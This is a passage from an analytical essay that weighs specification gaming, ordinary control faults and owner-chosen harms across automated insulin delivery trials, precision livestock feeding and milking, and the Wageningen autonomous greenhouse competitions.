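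The largest trial in type 2 diabetes is *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), with 319 people. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2025) reports that time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without it. U.S. Medicine's *Study Finds Beneficial AID Use Beyond Type 1 Diabetes* reports a 0.6-percentage-point difference in HbA1c in favour of automation after 13 weeks. According to ConsultantLive's *Automated insulin delivery effectively lowers HbA1c in type 2 diabetes*, the automated group used eight fewer units of insulin a day than before and had the trial's only episode of severe low blood sugar. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 people and found an average gain of 22 percentage points in time in range.

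Pregnancy is a harder test because the glucose range is tighter and insulin needs keep changing. Three randomised trials used systems with quite different lowest glucose targets. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* gives the figures for the first two. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy* (2025) gives those for the third, CIRCUIT, which randomised 91 women in Canada and Australia.

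| Trial | System | Lowest target (mg/dL) | Time in range, automated | Time in range, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiDAPT | CamAPS FX | 80 | 68% | 55% |
| CRISTAL | MiniMed 780G | 100 | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| CIRCUIT | Control-IQ | 112.5 | 65.4% | 50.3% |

The automated groups finished within three points of one another, while the usual-care groups were 13 points apart. The benefit therefore seems to have depended more on how well women did without automation than on how low the system's glucose target could be set. The overall difference in CRISTAL was not statistically significant, although women in the automated group spent less time below range (2.5% against 4.1%).

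These trials are good evidence against two ways of gaming the score. The first is raising time in range by dosing more aggressively and causing more lows. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, which pooled seven trials in type 1 diabetes, found nearly 12 percentage points more time in range and no significant change in daytime lows. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a trial of older MiniMed systems, participants who started with lower HbA1c spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL with automation than with injections. The second is improving the sensor's readings without improving the patient's glucose. HbA1c doesn't depend on the sensor, because laboratories measure it in blood, and it also fell.

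There is much less evidence on rare disasters. RADIANT's automated group included 125 people for 13 weeks, or about 31 person-years. None of them had a severe low, but that is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 per 100 person-years (the upper 95% limit). The trial of older MiniMed systems recorded 1.82 per 100 person-years with automation. At that rate, a group like RADIANT's would have about half an event on average, so zero would be unsurprising even if the newer system were no safer. The participants also knew which treatment they had, and the makers had a stake in the results. Insulet paid for RADIANT, and Tandem conducted the type 2 trial.

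### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term "physiologic closed-loop controlled device" for any machine that uses sensor feedback to automatically adjust something in a patient's body. Besides insulin systems, this covers some ventilators, anaesthesia machines and pumps that control blood pressure. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives the agency's advice to manufacturers. The advice is not binding, but federal quality rules separately require manufacturers to run a documented design process.

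FDA recommends that manufacturers look for hazards in the patient, the device and the user. Patients respond differently to the same dose, and one patient's response changes with illness or time of day. Sensors drift and connections fail. Users may come to trust the automation too much, lose track of the patient's condition, or forget how to manage without the device. FDA also recommends that manufacturers consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

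Much of the advice addresses the same failures that worry reward hacking researchers, but in engineering terms. A device giving oxygen to newborns usually uses readings from a clip-on pulse oximeter as a proxy for arterial oxygen saturation, and FDA wants manufacturers to measure how well the two agree across the patients who will use the device. To catch harms that the device's target leaves out, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the treatment's other effects on the body, such as anaesthetics lowering blood pressure or opioids slowing breathing. It also asks them to identify where the device departs from normal care, for example by using a single measurement when doctors would assess the whole patient.

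Testing can also catch simulator exploits, where a controller does well only because of an error in the patient model used to design it. The patient model used for testing generally differs from the design model, so it may not share the error. FDA also recommends checking a model's predictions against data that were not used to build it.

FDA suggests limits on the size of a dose, how fast the dose can change, and the total over time, including what "the body has not yet responded to". When the device detects a fault, it should switch to a safe fallback mode and tell the user why. It should also log its settings, mode changes and user inputs so that investigators can find the cause of an injury.

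FDA's advice is least specific about machine learning. The agency asks manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it and whether the training population resembles the intended patients, but leaves the test plan to discussion. The clinical evidence behind a new use can also be modest. In August 2024 FDA extended the use of Insulet's algorithm to type 2 diabetes. ACP's *Recall, expanded indication for different CGMs* (2024) describes a 13-week study of that use, which compared 289 patients with their own earlier results.

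### Meals that nobody ate

No sensor checks the wearer's carbohydrate entry, and honest mistakes are common. People overestimate 49% of meals with under 30 grams of carbohydrate and underestimate 64% of those with 60 grams or more, according to *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*.

Some users deliberately enter carbohydrate they do not eat, known as "fake carbs", to get more insulin. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, an interview study, a 46-year-old woman using an open-source system said that when changing her settings had not worked, she added fake carbs so that the loop "reacts a little more aggressively". The false entry raises the glucose forecast, so the controller doses for a rise that isn't coming.

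Doctors also recommend overstating carbohydrates during pregnancy. Pregnant women should have a fasting glucose of 70 to 95 mg/dL, but the 780G's lowest target is 100. Its safe meal bolus feature also reduces insulin doses that they need after eating. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* therefore suggests entering 10 to 70% more carbohydrate than the woman plans to eat, to "force a higher bolus". It cites the CRISTAL trial as one source for the technique, so the trial's results may partly reflect doses that the algorithm would otherwise have reduced. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* describes two patients on Control-IQ who still needed override doses or fake carbohydrates to correct high glucose.

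This advice rests mostly on clinical experience, and not all sources agree with it. A DiabetesNet pump handbook tells users who have too many lows not to enter fake carbs. The Italian statement suggests that Control-IQ users enter them at bedtime, but warns against relying on them to correct a high after a meal.

Entering 20 grams of carbohydrate that nobody eats would be dangerous for the invented patient from before. It adds 2 units of insulin, enough to lower glucose by 85 mg/dL. If half of the daily 40 units is basal insulin, the basal flow is about 0.8 units an hour. Suspending it for two hours withholds only 1.7 units, most of which would have acted later than the bolus. Closed-loop systems cannot make up for an excessive bolus given for overestimated carbohydrate, according to *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*.

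The controller did not produce the false entry, so this is not specification gaming by the controller. By the test used earlier, it is closest to a sensor fault, with the wearer as the sensor. But unlike dust, which settles on a thermometer whatever the fans do, fake carb entries are a response to the controller's behavior. If a manufacturer tightens a limit to make the pump safer, some users will probably enter larger false meals, and the limit will protect them less than tests with honest entries would suggest. This is a gap in the engineers' case. They can treat honest counting errors as noise, but fake entries all overstate carbs, and the overstatement may grow as the limit tightens.

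In the pregnancy cases, the users had a better objective than the device, because they knew what glucose level pregnancy requires and the device did not target it. Lowering the target removes part of their motive to work around the device, and AiDAPT's system already allows targets suitable for pregnancy.

Manufacturers can also reduce the information that users have to enter. The iLet system starts from body weight alone and lets people describe a meal only as "Less", "Usual for me" or "More". Users can still overstate a usual meal by choosing "More", but they can't add an exact number of grams of carbohydrate. *Closed-loop systems* reports that in a trial of over 200 people, time in range was 65% with iLet and 54% in the comparison group.

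A fully closed loop would not need users to enter meals, and a new consensus sets out what it must achieve (Isaacs 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*). In a small trial of Vivera, a new MiniMed algorithm, 24 adults used the system with and without announcing meals, and early results suggest that it may meet glucose targets either way (Bellini 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*). Vivera also has a lower glucose target than the company's current systems, which MedTech Dive reports could help in pregnancy.

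Removing the meal entry protects against false inputs but makes the delay worse, because the controller can only react after glucose starts to rise. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* tested two open-source algorithms without giving them any information about meals. Both delivered too much insulin after a breakfast of fast-absorbing carbohydrate, and some pigs needed sugar to bring their glucose back up. Neither algorithm caused such lows after mixed meals.

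### Harms that the limits miss

A dose limit protects against the error its designer anticipated, but a dose well below the limit can still be harmful. Some glucose sensors that the FDA recalled in 2024 gave falsely high readings. Such readings can cause the controller to give too much insulin over a series of doses that are each within the limit.

The same can happen after a low. People treat a low by eating sugar, but the 780G, Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 have no way to record this. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* warns that on the 780G, the rapid rise that follows can trigger automatic correction doses and cause another low. Every component works as specified. After clinicians noticed the pattern, they found a remedy, a temporary target of 150 mg/dL that stops the corrections. CamAPS FX lets users mark the sugar as treatment for a low, so that the algorithm gives no insulin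 for it. The engineers' view is that progress happens this way, but some patients have to have a second low before anyone notices the problem.

Safety features can also cause harm. Suspending basal insulin for long periods prevents low blood glucose but may increase the risk of ketosis, a build-up of acids that the body produces when it is short of insulin. A glucose sensor does not measure these acids. CIRCUIT recorded three cases of ketoacidosis, the dangerous form of ketosis, two with automation and one with usual care. That is too few to tell whether automation raises the risk.

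FDA warns that a device that adjusts treatment automatically can hold a vital sign steady while the patient's condition worsens. Because the vital sign stays normal, it doesn't set off an alarm. The sign of trouble is the rising dose, which a nurse might miss because the device is making the adjustments. The agency therefore recommends that devices display how much treatment they are giving and have given, with alarms where necessary, and alert the user if delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected.

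## The case that owners choose the cost: automation on livestock farms

If an insulin pump's target is wrong, the person wearing it suffers. On a livestock farm, the owner sets the target and keeps the profit, while the animals bear most of the harm. Several animal welfare scholars therefore worry at least as much about the targets owners set for automatic systems as about faults in those systems.

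These scholars' argument applies to specification gaming, though they do not write about it. If a company knows that its feeding system makes birds lame and keeps the setting because the birds still sell, the system is doing what the company chose, not gaming its specification. A farm worker following the same instructions by hand would produce the same lameness. Better software would not stop the harm, which will continue until the owner wants something different or until a law or a customer makes the harm expensive.

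Supporters of this view may count harms that owners did not choose, since they can call any harm on a farm the owner's choice after the fact. A reasonable test is whether the owner would leave the system unchanged after learning of the harm.

Farms made such trade-offs before they had controllers. In *Technology and responsibility*, the philosopher Werkheiser (2020) describes how large pig farms decide how much to feed their animals. Pigs differ in how much they need, but paying people to monitor each one is too expensive, so farms feed all of them at or near the level of the biggest eaters. This maximises weight gain but leaves some pigs overfed and unhealthy. Feeding every pig the average amount would reduce the problem, but Werkheiser doubts that farmers would accept the lost growth.

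Precision livestock farming (PLF), the continuous automatic monitoring of farm animals, sometimes with automatic control, could give each pig the amount it needs, which would be better for the pig and cheaper for the farmer. Werkheiser accepts that PLF may bring many such joint gains, because present farms have room to improve both welfare and profit. He is concerned about what happens when one can no longer be improved without reducing the other. Profit and welfare cannot both be maximized, so somebody has to rank them, and that ranking is built into the equipment.

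### Twelve threats

Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa (2022) make the argument most systematically in *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare*. They sort the threats into four groups and acknowledge that the evidence for them varies a good deal.

Four of the threats are direct harms to animals: technical failures, injury or stress from the equipment, poorly validated algorithms, and attention to what is easy to measure at the expense of what matters. On Danish pig and cattle farms, technology breakdowns are a risk factor for neglect. Researchers had to redesign a tracking device for chickens because it injured them, and the new version then filled with red mites. Only 14% of the systems on sale for assessing dairy cow welfare have had an external validation trial. These are mostly engineering faults, and Tuyttens and colleagues propose engineering remedies, such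 as malfunction alarms, backup plans and certification before sale. Kleen and Guatteo (2023), in *Precision Livestock Farming*, point out that some cow sensors would count as medical devices if used on people, yet hardly any rules cover their safety or effectiveness.

The tendency to track what is easy to measure is harder to fix with better engineering, because it affects what counts as a fault. An algorithm may treat the herd's average state as normal and raise an alarm only when an animal departs from it, in which case it raises no alarm when the whole herd is doing badly.

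Three more threats involve the farmer, who may trust the system too much or too little, spend less time with the animals, and lose the skill of noticing when something is wrong. Automation could free time for looking after animals, but Tuyttens and colleagues think competition is more likely to push farmers to use that time to keep more of them. The remaining contact may also be worse for the animals, since machines take over feeding and milking while people still do the vaccinating and herding.

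Two threats concern how farming changes. PLF costs less per animal on large farms, which favours intensive production. Farms may also adapt their housing to the equipment. For example, a camera can pick out animals more easily against a plain background, so a farm that relies on cameras has a reason to keep its pens bare, although animals need things to explore and do.

The last three threats are to the moral status of farm animals. People may come to care even less about species that nobody monitors individually, see animals more as instruments, and eat more of them as prices fall. Tuyttens and colleagues call this speculation, and they know of no studies of PLF's effects on society.

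The owner's-choice view therefore depends most on the weakest evidence, which concerns the broad changes in farming that would follow from a steady preference for output. The evidence is strongest for broken or badly tested equipment, which owners don't want.

### What researchers build and what farms buy

Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues warn in *Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World* (2020) that health and productivity may come to define welfare if precision livestock farming (PLF) keeps concentrating on them. Producers have long regarded a healthy animal as essentially a productive one. Barn sensors collect plenty of data on growth, feed and disease, but very little on whether the animals are frightened or bored. If inspectors and supermarkets then accept these data as the measure of welfare, nobody will record that the rest went unmeasured.

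This would be worse than leaving a harm out of one controller's objective. People can discover an omitted harm by comparing the score with the goal, but not if they have redefined the goal to match the score. Buller and colleagues do not oppose the technology, however. They think sensors could provide data on all twelve criteria, including social behaviour and pain, used by Welfare Quality, a European project for assessing farm animal welfare.

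Research on PLF does address welfare. Rowe, Dawkins and Gebhardt-Henrich (2019), in *A Systematic Review of Precision Livestock Farming in the Poultry Sector*, examined 264 publications and found that health and welfare were the only goal in 40%, compared with 27% for production. But these were stated goals, and 96% of the publications described prototypes.

Tuyttens and colleagues cite a survey of Italian farms in which 48.6% had automatic detection of oestrus, which shows when to inseminate a cow, and only 0.2% had automatic monitoring of how cows walk. Manufacturers had brought at least eleven accelerometer systems for oestrus to market, but only two sensors for lameness. This can happen without anyone deciding against welfare, because products that raise output find buyers and the others remain prototypes. John and colleagues describe a similar blind selection in their account of proxy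 failure.

It is less clear that farmers knowingly accept the lameness. According to *Association between Milk Electrical Conductivity Biomarkers with Lameness in Dairy Cows*, between 26 and 54% of cows are clinically lame, a lame cow gives around 20% less milk, and herd managers seem to grossly underestimate the problem. A farmer who doesn't notice this loss hasn't chosen to accept it. Some of the harm that looks like the owner's choice therefore probably comes from ignorance, and better information could reduce it without changing what the owner wants.

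### Climate control and fish feeding

The controllers in animal houses mostly measure temperature and humidity and hold them near set values. The interests of the owner and the animals largely agree here, because an animal that is too hot or too cold uses energy from its feed to regulate its temperature and grows more slowly. But these controllers do not detect other harms, such as the respiratory disease in the Korean broiler house.

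Berckmans (2026), in *Precision livestock farming*, says that climate control is often worse than it was twenty years ago. Equipment companies used to send experts to help farmers set their controllers, but they have cut these jobs to save money, and now nobody on the farm understands the software. He gives no measurements to support this. If he is right, badly set controllers are harming both the animals and the owner. He expects the same risk with AI climate control.

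Automatic feeders on fish farms often use underwater cameras or pellet sensors to detect uneaten feed, and they slow down or stop when the fish lose interest. They are meant to help fish grow without wasting feed, which is expensive and pollutes the water. The feeder responds to the appetite of the whole cage, so a few fish that cannot reach the food barely affect it, and injuries or parasites affect it only when they make many fish lose their appetite. Tuyttens and colleagues note that farms adopt welfare monitoring less readily for fish and chickens than for dairy cows because each animal is worth less.

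### Hens at exactly the right weight

Precision feeding is a better test of the owner's-choice view because researchers have measured both what the farm gains and how the animals fare. One of the most revealing trials involved broiler breeders, the chickens whose offspring farms raise for meat. Breeding for fast growth has given these birds very large appetites, but the weight that producers consider best for reproduction has hardly changed, so farms severely restrict their feed. When the whole flock eats together once a day or every other day, the stronger birds take more than their share.

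*Lifetime productivity of conventionally and precision-fed broiler breeders* (Zuidhof, 2018) tested a feeding station that admits one bird at a time. When a bird walks in, the door closes and the station weighs it. If the bird is below the target weight for its age, it gets 45 seconds with a small amount of feed. If it is above the target, the station gently ejects it unfed.

The trial began with 480 young hens, half of them on the stations and half fed as a group once a day. At 22 weeks Zuidhof moved the birds into pens of 24 hens and two roosters, and followed them to 52 weeks. The main results were:

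| Measure | Feeding station | Group feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in hens' body weight at 22 weeks | 2% | 14% |
| Feed per kilogram gained, weeks 2 to 22 | 3.72 kg | 3.89 kg |
| Fertile eggs | 90.9% | 87.1% |
| Eggs per hen by 52 weeks | 64.9 | 89.1 |

The station controlled weight almost perfectly, and the hens laid 27% fewer eggs. Zuidhof had expected the opposite, since birds of equal weight should be ready to breed at the same time. Some hens had still not begun to lay at 43 weeks. He then raised the target weight by 400 grams, and laying appeared to increase about two weeks later. In another experiment he cites, by van der Klein and colleagues, station-fed hens at the recommended weight laid 72% as many eggs as hens with a target weight 22% higher.

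Zuidhof hypothesizes that frequent small meals change the bird's metabolism, so that a weight high enough to trigger laying under daily feeding is no longer enough. This does not fully explain the result, because a third group, which he moved from the stations to daily feeding at 22 weeks, also laid fewer eggs (71.3). Whatever the mechanism, the target weight was a proxy for readiness to breed that was adequate for birds fed once a day but not after the feeding method changed. Similarly, insulin spending stopped tracking health in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated patient when the controller changed.

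The owner did not choose this cost, because these hens are kept for their eggs. It was not specification gaming either, because the station applied a fixed rule and did not search for a better score. Zuidhof treated the problem as a wrong setting and changed it, as a control engineer would.

The birds' hunger fits the owner's-choice view much better. Between 2 and 22 weeks of age, hens on the stations averaged 61 visits and ten meals a day, so they left unfed 51 times. A bird that keeps returning to a feeder is probably hungry, though some visits may reflect restlessness or a lack of anything else to do. The station's database recorded every visit, but the feeding rule used only the bird's weight, so a hungry bird at its target weight got nothing.

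The stations may still be better for the birds than what they replace. *Feeding, foraging, and feather pecking behaviours* (Girard, Zuidhof and Bench, 2017) compared precision feeding with feeding every other day, using six pens of 45 young hens for each method. The precision-fed birds pecked one another's feathers about a fifth as often and sat more. They also pecked more at the drinkers. Girard and colleagues take this as a sign that the birds still wanted to eat, and conclude that precision feeding reduces hunger without eliminating it. The industry restricts feed to control growth and get more chicks, and the resulting hunger is well known. The owner has kept the policy after learning of the harm, and the controller has made that harm somewhat milder.

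The birds also had to learn to use the station, and 88 of the 280 on the system (31%) did not adapt at once when individual feeding began. Staff identified them from missing meals in the database and retrained them, but at 23 days the 14 lightest of these birds weighed two-thirds as much as birds that had needed no help. A commercial farm with less staff time per bird might lose such animals.

Production figures leave out most of this. *Precision feeding and precision nutrition*, a 2021 review, reports a 4.6% gain in feed efficiency for precision-fed breeders and estimates that it could save Australian producers more than $60 million. The review mentions welfare only as a possible advantage and gives no measurements of it.

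### Sows, piglets and a thinner margin

For pregnant sows, precision feeding changes the composition of the feed more than the amount. Farms conventionally give every sow the same feed throughout pregnancy, which gives most of them more nutrients than they need. Cloutier, Galiot and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Precision Feeding During Gestation on the Performance of Sows*, instead mixed a rich and a poor feed in proportions that followed each sow's estimated needs. This is only partly a closed loop, because the system estimates those needs with a model and does not measure the sow's nutritional state from day to day.

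The study compared four diets in about 500 sows over three cycles of pregnancy and nursing. Of the two conventional diets, one provided a constant daily amount of feed and the other provided less early in pregnancy and more at the end. The other two were precision diets. One was based on the average needs of sows with the same number of litters, and the other also used each sow's own weight at breeding.

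The precision diets reduced nitrogen intake by 10 to 13% and phosphorus intake by 6 to 9%, which saves nutrients and reduces pollution. The evidence that they also lowered piglet mortality is mixed. In the first cycle, 8.7% of piglets died before weaning on the litter-number diet and 10.3% on the individual diet, compared with 11.3% on the constant conventional diet and 13.8% on the other conventional diet. Only the differences from the 13.8% were statistically significant. In the second cycle, mortality on the litter-number diet tended to be higher. In their conclusion, Cloutier and colleagues also credit precision feeding with fewer deaths during nursing in the third cycle, but their detailed results show a difference only in stillbirths.

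Six weeks after weaning, piglets whose mothers had eaten the individual diet, the more precise of the two, had 10% less bone mineral than piglets whose mothers had eaten the constant diet. This comparison used scans of one piglet per pen. The likely cause is too little calcium. In the first month of pregnancy, the individual diet supplied 14% less calcium than the litter-number diet, and sows in their first pregnancy tended to have less calcium in their blood. Another group has since found that diets based on the same model of requirements supply too little calcium for bone.

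No farmer gains from weak bones in piglets, so this looks like an error in the model. The surplus in conventional feed had protected the animals from such errors, and precision feeding removed it. Cloutier and colleagues recommend the litter-number diet for commercial farms, with a safety margin added to the estimated requirements. Their trial provides less evidence about the sows' own welfare. Slightly more sows on the precision diets were culled, but the difference was not significant. An infection made many sows lame in the first cycle, whatever their diet, and the results include no comparison of lameness between diets.

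### Milking without a milker

A milking robot lets cows choose when to be milked and rewards them with feed. Farms buy robots largely to save labour. The robot records how often each cow comes, how much milk each quarter of her udder gives, and the quality of the milk, but these readings give only indirect evidence about the condition of her feet and her place in the herd.

Opinions differ on whether cows benefit from milking robots. Werkheiser discusses the possibility that they give cows more autonomy, because each cow decides when to be milked. Tuyttens and colleagues point to studies linking the robots with the spread of udder infections, and argue that they disrupt cows' habit of doing things together and encourage farms to keep cows indoors. Some faults harm the farmer as well as the cow. *Comparing the Performance of Automatic Milking Systems through Dynamic Testing* (2024) measured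 four brands on farms and found that robots do not always prevent overmilking, in which the machine keeps sucking after the milk stops flowing. This can damage the teats and raises the risk of mastitis, an udder infection that reduces the farmer's milk yield. The paper proposes testing the machines in use and adjusting them.

The evidence shows no clear effect on lameness. *Minimally Invasive Markers of Stress and Production Parameters in Dairy Cows* (2020) followed a herd before and after its farm installed robots. The researchers expected lameness to fall, because the cows no longer had to stand waiting or turn sharp corners in and out of the parlour, but it rose slightly, though not significantly. The new layout had too little room at one exit for the disinfecting footbath that the cows used to walk through five times a week. The cows were also lamest in summer, when they walked further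 to pasture, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the robots. The loss of the footbaths is still a good example of a drawback that no one put in the objective or meant to accept.

*Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany* (2024) found no severely lame cows on the most automated farms. It attributes this to automatic bedding, which only these farms had and which gave the cows cleaner, drier and softer places to lie. The study compared different farms, which may also differ in money and management. But the result counts against any simple claim that more automation means worse welfare, and it suggests that what a farm automates matters more than how much.

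### Finding sick animals sooner

PLF's defenders deny that output and welfare are opposed. Berckmans argues that an animal uses feed energy first to keep its body running, fight infection, regulate its temperature, move about and cope with stress, and that only what is left over becomes meat, milk or eggs. A sick or frightened animal therefore turns less of its feed into these products, so even an owner who cares only about efficiency has a reason to prevent illness and fear.

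Berckmans's best evidence is a test on a pig farm in which microphones monitored the pigs for coughing and the farmer could not see the alerts. The pigs were already ill when fattening began, but the farmer started treatment only after ten days. He treated a second infection five days after the monitor had detected it, and never noticed a third. The pigs ate much less during each infection, so both they and the farmer would have gained from earlier treatment. The test shows that the monitor can be faster than a farmer, but not how much healthier the pigs would have been with the alerts, and Berckmans gives no count of false alarms.

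Cameras can also detect lameness from the way a cow arches her back. In 223 videos of 90 cows, the analysis identified 91% of the lame ones, and it worked better when it compared each cow with her own normal posture than with the herd's. (Berckmans's figures for false alarms are inconsistent, because he describes a fall from 22% to 6% as four percentage points.) Another group trained piglets to associate a sound with a sweet reward, then played the sound during fights, which stopped 75% of the aggressive acts. Adding an algorithm that detects fights could make this a closed loop that directly benefits the animals.

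Detection helps only if someone acts on it. In a study by Hogeveen and colleagues, which Tuyttens and colleagues cite, dairy farmers checked the cow after only 21% of disease alerts. They were more likely to check on weekdays and when there were fewer than 20 alerts a day. This may be why benefits on working farms have been hard to demonstrate. Kleen and Guatteo found few studies showing that precision livestock farming had a measurable effect on the health or productivity of dairy cows. More recent reviews describe similar gaps for other animals. Brassó, Komlósi and Várszegi (2025), in *Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare*, found mostly experimental data and few reports from practice. *Integrated Welfare Monitoring in Laying Hens* (2026) lists the lack of large trials on commercial farms among the barriers to adoption.

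Even with better trials, the energy argument would give the owner a reason to prevent suffering only when it reduces output, not when it leaves output unchanged or helps to raise it, as the hunger of broiler breeders does. It also doesn't determine what the owner will do with an early warning. Kleen and Guatteo describe a dairy system that identifies cows at high risk of mastitis as early as their first lactation. Its recommendations include not breeding from such a cow, or culling her early.

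## Do controllers of real crops exploit their score? The Wageningen greenhouse competitions

Unlike the hens' feeding station, the teams in the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge search for a better score. Wageningen University & Research (WUR) has run this competition four times since 2018, always with real plants. Each team gets an identical 96-square-metre greenhouse compartment, learns how the organisers will calculate profit, and then controls the crop remotely for six weeks to six months. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* states that nobody else has described experiments of this kind with full real-world data, so most of the evidence on whether controllers of real crops game their scores comes from these four contests.

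The three views make different predictions about these competitions. If optimisers game their scores, the most profitable crops should be worse in some way the profit formula leaves out. If the failures are ordinary control faults, the losing teams should have the worst crops, because a broken data link or a misread image hurts both the plants and the profit. If owners choose which harm to accept, the organisers should have known what the formula left out, and different rules should have led to different damage.

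| Edition | What earned money | Most profitable team | Its net profit | Reference compartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, cucumber | Fruits, by weight and defects | Sonoma | €24.78 per m² | €21.18 per m² |
| 2020, cherry tomato | Kilograms of fruit, by sugar content and season | Automatoes | €6.86 per m² | €3.10 per m² |
| 2022, lettuce | Heads, by weight and visible defects | Koala | €5.93 per m² | €4.64 per m² |
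| 2024, dwarf tomato | Pots, by weight and dry matter of ripe fruit | IDEAS | €0.34 per m² per day | €0.13 per m² per day |

Profits are not comparable between editions because their rules included different costs. Experienced Dutch growers ran the reference compartment in 2018 and 2020. In 2024 the organisers ran it with their own algorithm, so that edition has no direct comparison with human growers.

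### Cucumbers and cherry tomatoes

In 2018, net profit made up 50% of the score, a jury's opinion of the algorithm 30%, and sustainability 20%. Sustainability covered energy, carbon dioxide, water and pesticide per kilogram of cucumbers. A cucumber above 375 grams without defects earned the full price of €0.30 to €0.40, depending on the week. A somewhat lighter or defective one earned 15% less, and one under 300 grams earned nothing.

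Sonoma earned 17% more than the growers, and the other four teams earned less than the growers. Its advantage came mainly from light. The team gave the plants as much lamplight as it could and adjusted temperature and carbon dioxide to suit. The figures in *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* show no obvious hidden drawback to this. Sonoma used more electricity per kilogram than the growers, but less heat and water and about the same amount of pesticide (0.35 ml against 0.34 ml).

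The plants that did suffer belonged to losing teams. AiCU kept more fruits per square metre than any other team in a rather cool, dim greenhouse, and its plants aborted a very large share of them. The Croperators also left more fruits on the plants than the plants could feed, and lost about 30% of them. Connection problems and several days with very little water in October reduced deep_greens' harvest, and the team never recovered, finishing with a profit of €7.38. A score based on profit alone is hard to game with a cucumber crop because plants under this kind of stress drop their fruit and the team loses the income.

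The growers had the fewest aborted fruits. They had used little lamplight at the start because they believed this would prepare the plants for autumn. Growers also generally keep fewer fruits on a plant than it might support, in case the weather turns dull. This caution lowers profit in a normal season but helps in a bad one. We can't tell from a single season whether Sonoma's plants had less in reserve for bad weather.

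The cherry tomato contest ran from December 2019 to the end of May 2020. The price per kilogram rose with the fruit's Brix value, a measure of its dissolved sugar. WUR's laboratory also calculated a flavour rating that had no effect on the price, so it can be used to check whether teams raised the sugar reading without making better tomatoes. Fruit with more sugar also had better flavour ratings, and the growers' own fruit mostly rated low on both. This is only weak evidence that the teams did not exploit the sugar measure, because sugar is itself an input to the flavour formula, along with acidity, juiciness, firmness and fruit weight.

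All five teams earned more than the growers, by margins from €0.09 to €3.76 per square metre. (The income and cost columns in *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* imply higher profits than its profit column, but the growers come last either way.) Every team kept people in the decision loop.

The growers lost even though their harvest was among the three largest. Shortly before the end, they doubled the number of stems to eight per square metre to get two more clusters of fruit from each stem. This increased the harvest but reduced their profit, because the rules charged labour by the stem. The margin over the growers therefore partly measures how closely each side followed the formula. WUR's *Greenhouse competition* (2024) reports that autonomous growing gave results similar to growers' in AGROS, a WUR cucumber project.

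Two of the winning team's choices might look like gaming, but there are reasons to doubt that either was. Automatoes saved heat by ventilating less and tolerating high humidity, which encourages disease. Over a six-month crop, though, a serious outbreak would have had time to reduce the harvest and therefore the score. The team also turned the heat up towards the end, when the plants themselves no longer had any value under the rules, probably to ripen the last fruit. A grower about to clear a greenhouse has no further use for the plants either, and the growers in the reference compartment also cut off the tips of their plants in April so that the remaining fruit would ripen in time.

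### Lettuce: crowding with a penalty for damage

In 2022 the algorithms had to decide how closely to space the plants during growth. They could begin with 92 heads per square metre and thin them in steps to as few as 15. Close spacing raises income per square metre by saving floor space, but neighbouring heads then compete for light.

*Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) describes a price rule that took visible damage into account. A good head of at least 250 grams earned €0.50, and one of 220 to 250 grams earned €0.40. Lighter or visibly deformed heads earned nothing. The teams grew one practice crop, and the second crop decided the contest.

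MondayLettuce had the densest crop, averaging 36.7 heads per square metre. It earned €11.83 per square metre, out of a possible €18.35 if every head had been of the best class, and lost €0.47 after costs. Koala averaged 30.4 heads, earned €14.16 out of a possible €15.20, spent nothing on lamplight, and won. The reference compartment beat the other four teams.

Petropoulou and colleagues suggest thinning the crop when leaves cover about 98% of the ground, because crops that stayed crowded beyond that point had more deformed heads and tip burn, a browning of the leaf edges. But VeggieMight had the fewest heads per square metre and still had both problems, so crowding cannot be the only cause. DigitalCucumbers' plants were supposedly badly misshapen from early crowding, yet its reported income matches what it would have earned if every head had sold at full price.

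Still, the densest crop was the only one to lose money. Teams could profit from crowding their lettuce, but only until graders could see the damage. Two years later the organisers again let algorithms choose the spacing, but the price no longer depended on how the plants looked.

### Dwarf tomatoes: a price for fruit on a plant sold for its looks

The 2024 crop was a dwarf cherry tomato that grows in a 13-centimetre pot and needs only one harvest. Before the trial, WUR described the product as a whole plant with ripe and almost-ripe tomatoes, so buyers can watch the last ones turn red at home.

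The organisers acknowledge that the real value of such a plant is ornamental. They could not find an unambiguous way to work out that value from camera images or from measurements such as weight, so they priced the pots by their ripe fruit. Ripe fruit weight is much better suited to a second use they had in mind, in which a grower would pick the fruit, perhaps with robots, and sell it as ordinary cherry tomatoes.

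A pot was worth nothing if less than a third of its fruit was red. Above that threshold, the basic price rose with the weight of ripe fruit, up to a maximum of €1.80 at 150 grams. Fruit with more dry matter, which tends to taste better, earned a few cents extra. Every team's pots averaged well over 150 grams, from 219 grams for IDEAS to 283 grams for Tomatonuts, and the excess earned nothing. Once a plant had 150 grams of ripe fruit, a team could gain much more by fitting in more plants than by growing that plant bigger.

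All compartments started with 56 pots per square metre. The algorithms could thin them to 42, then 30, then 20, skip steps, or leave the spacing unchanged. The rulebook, WUR's *4th International Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* (2024), gave 75% of the points for net profit, 25% for biological pest control and none for the shape of the plants.

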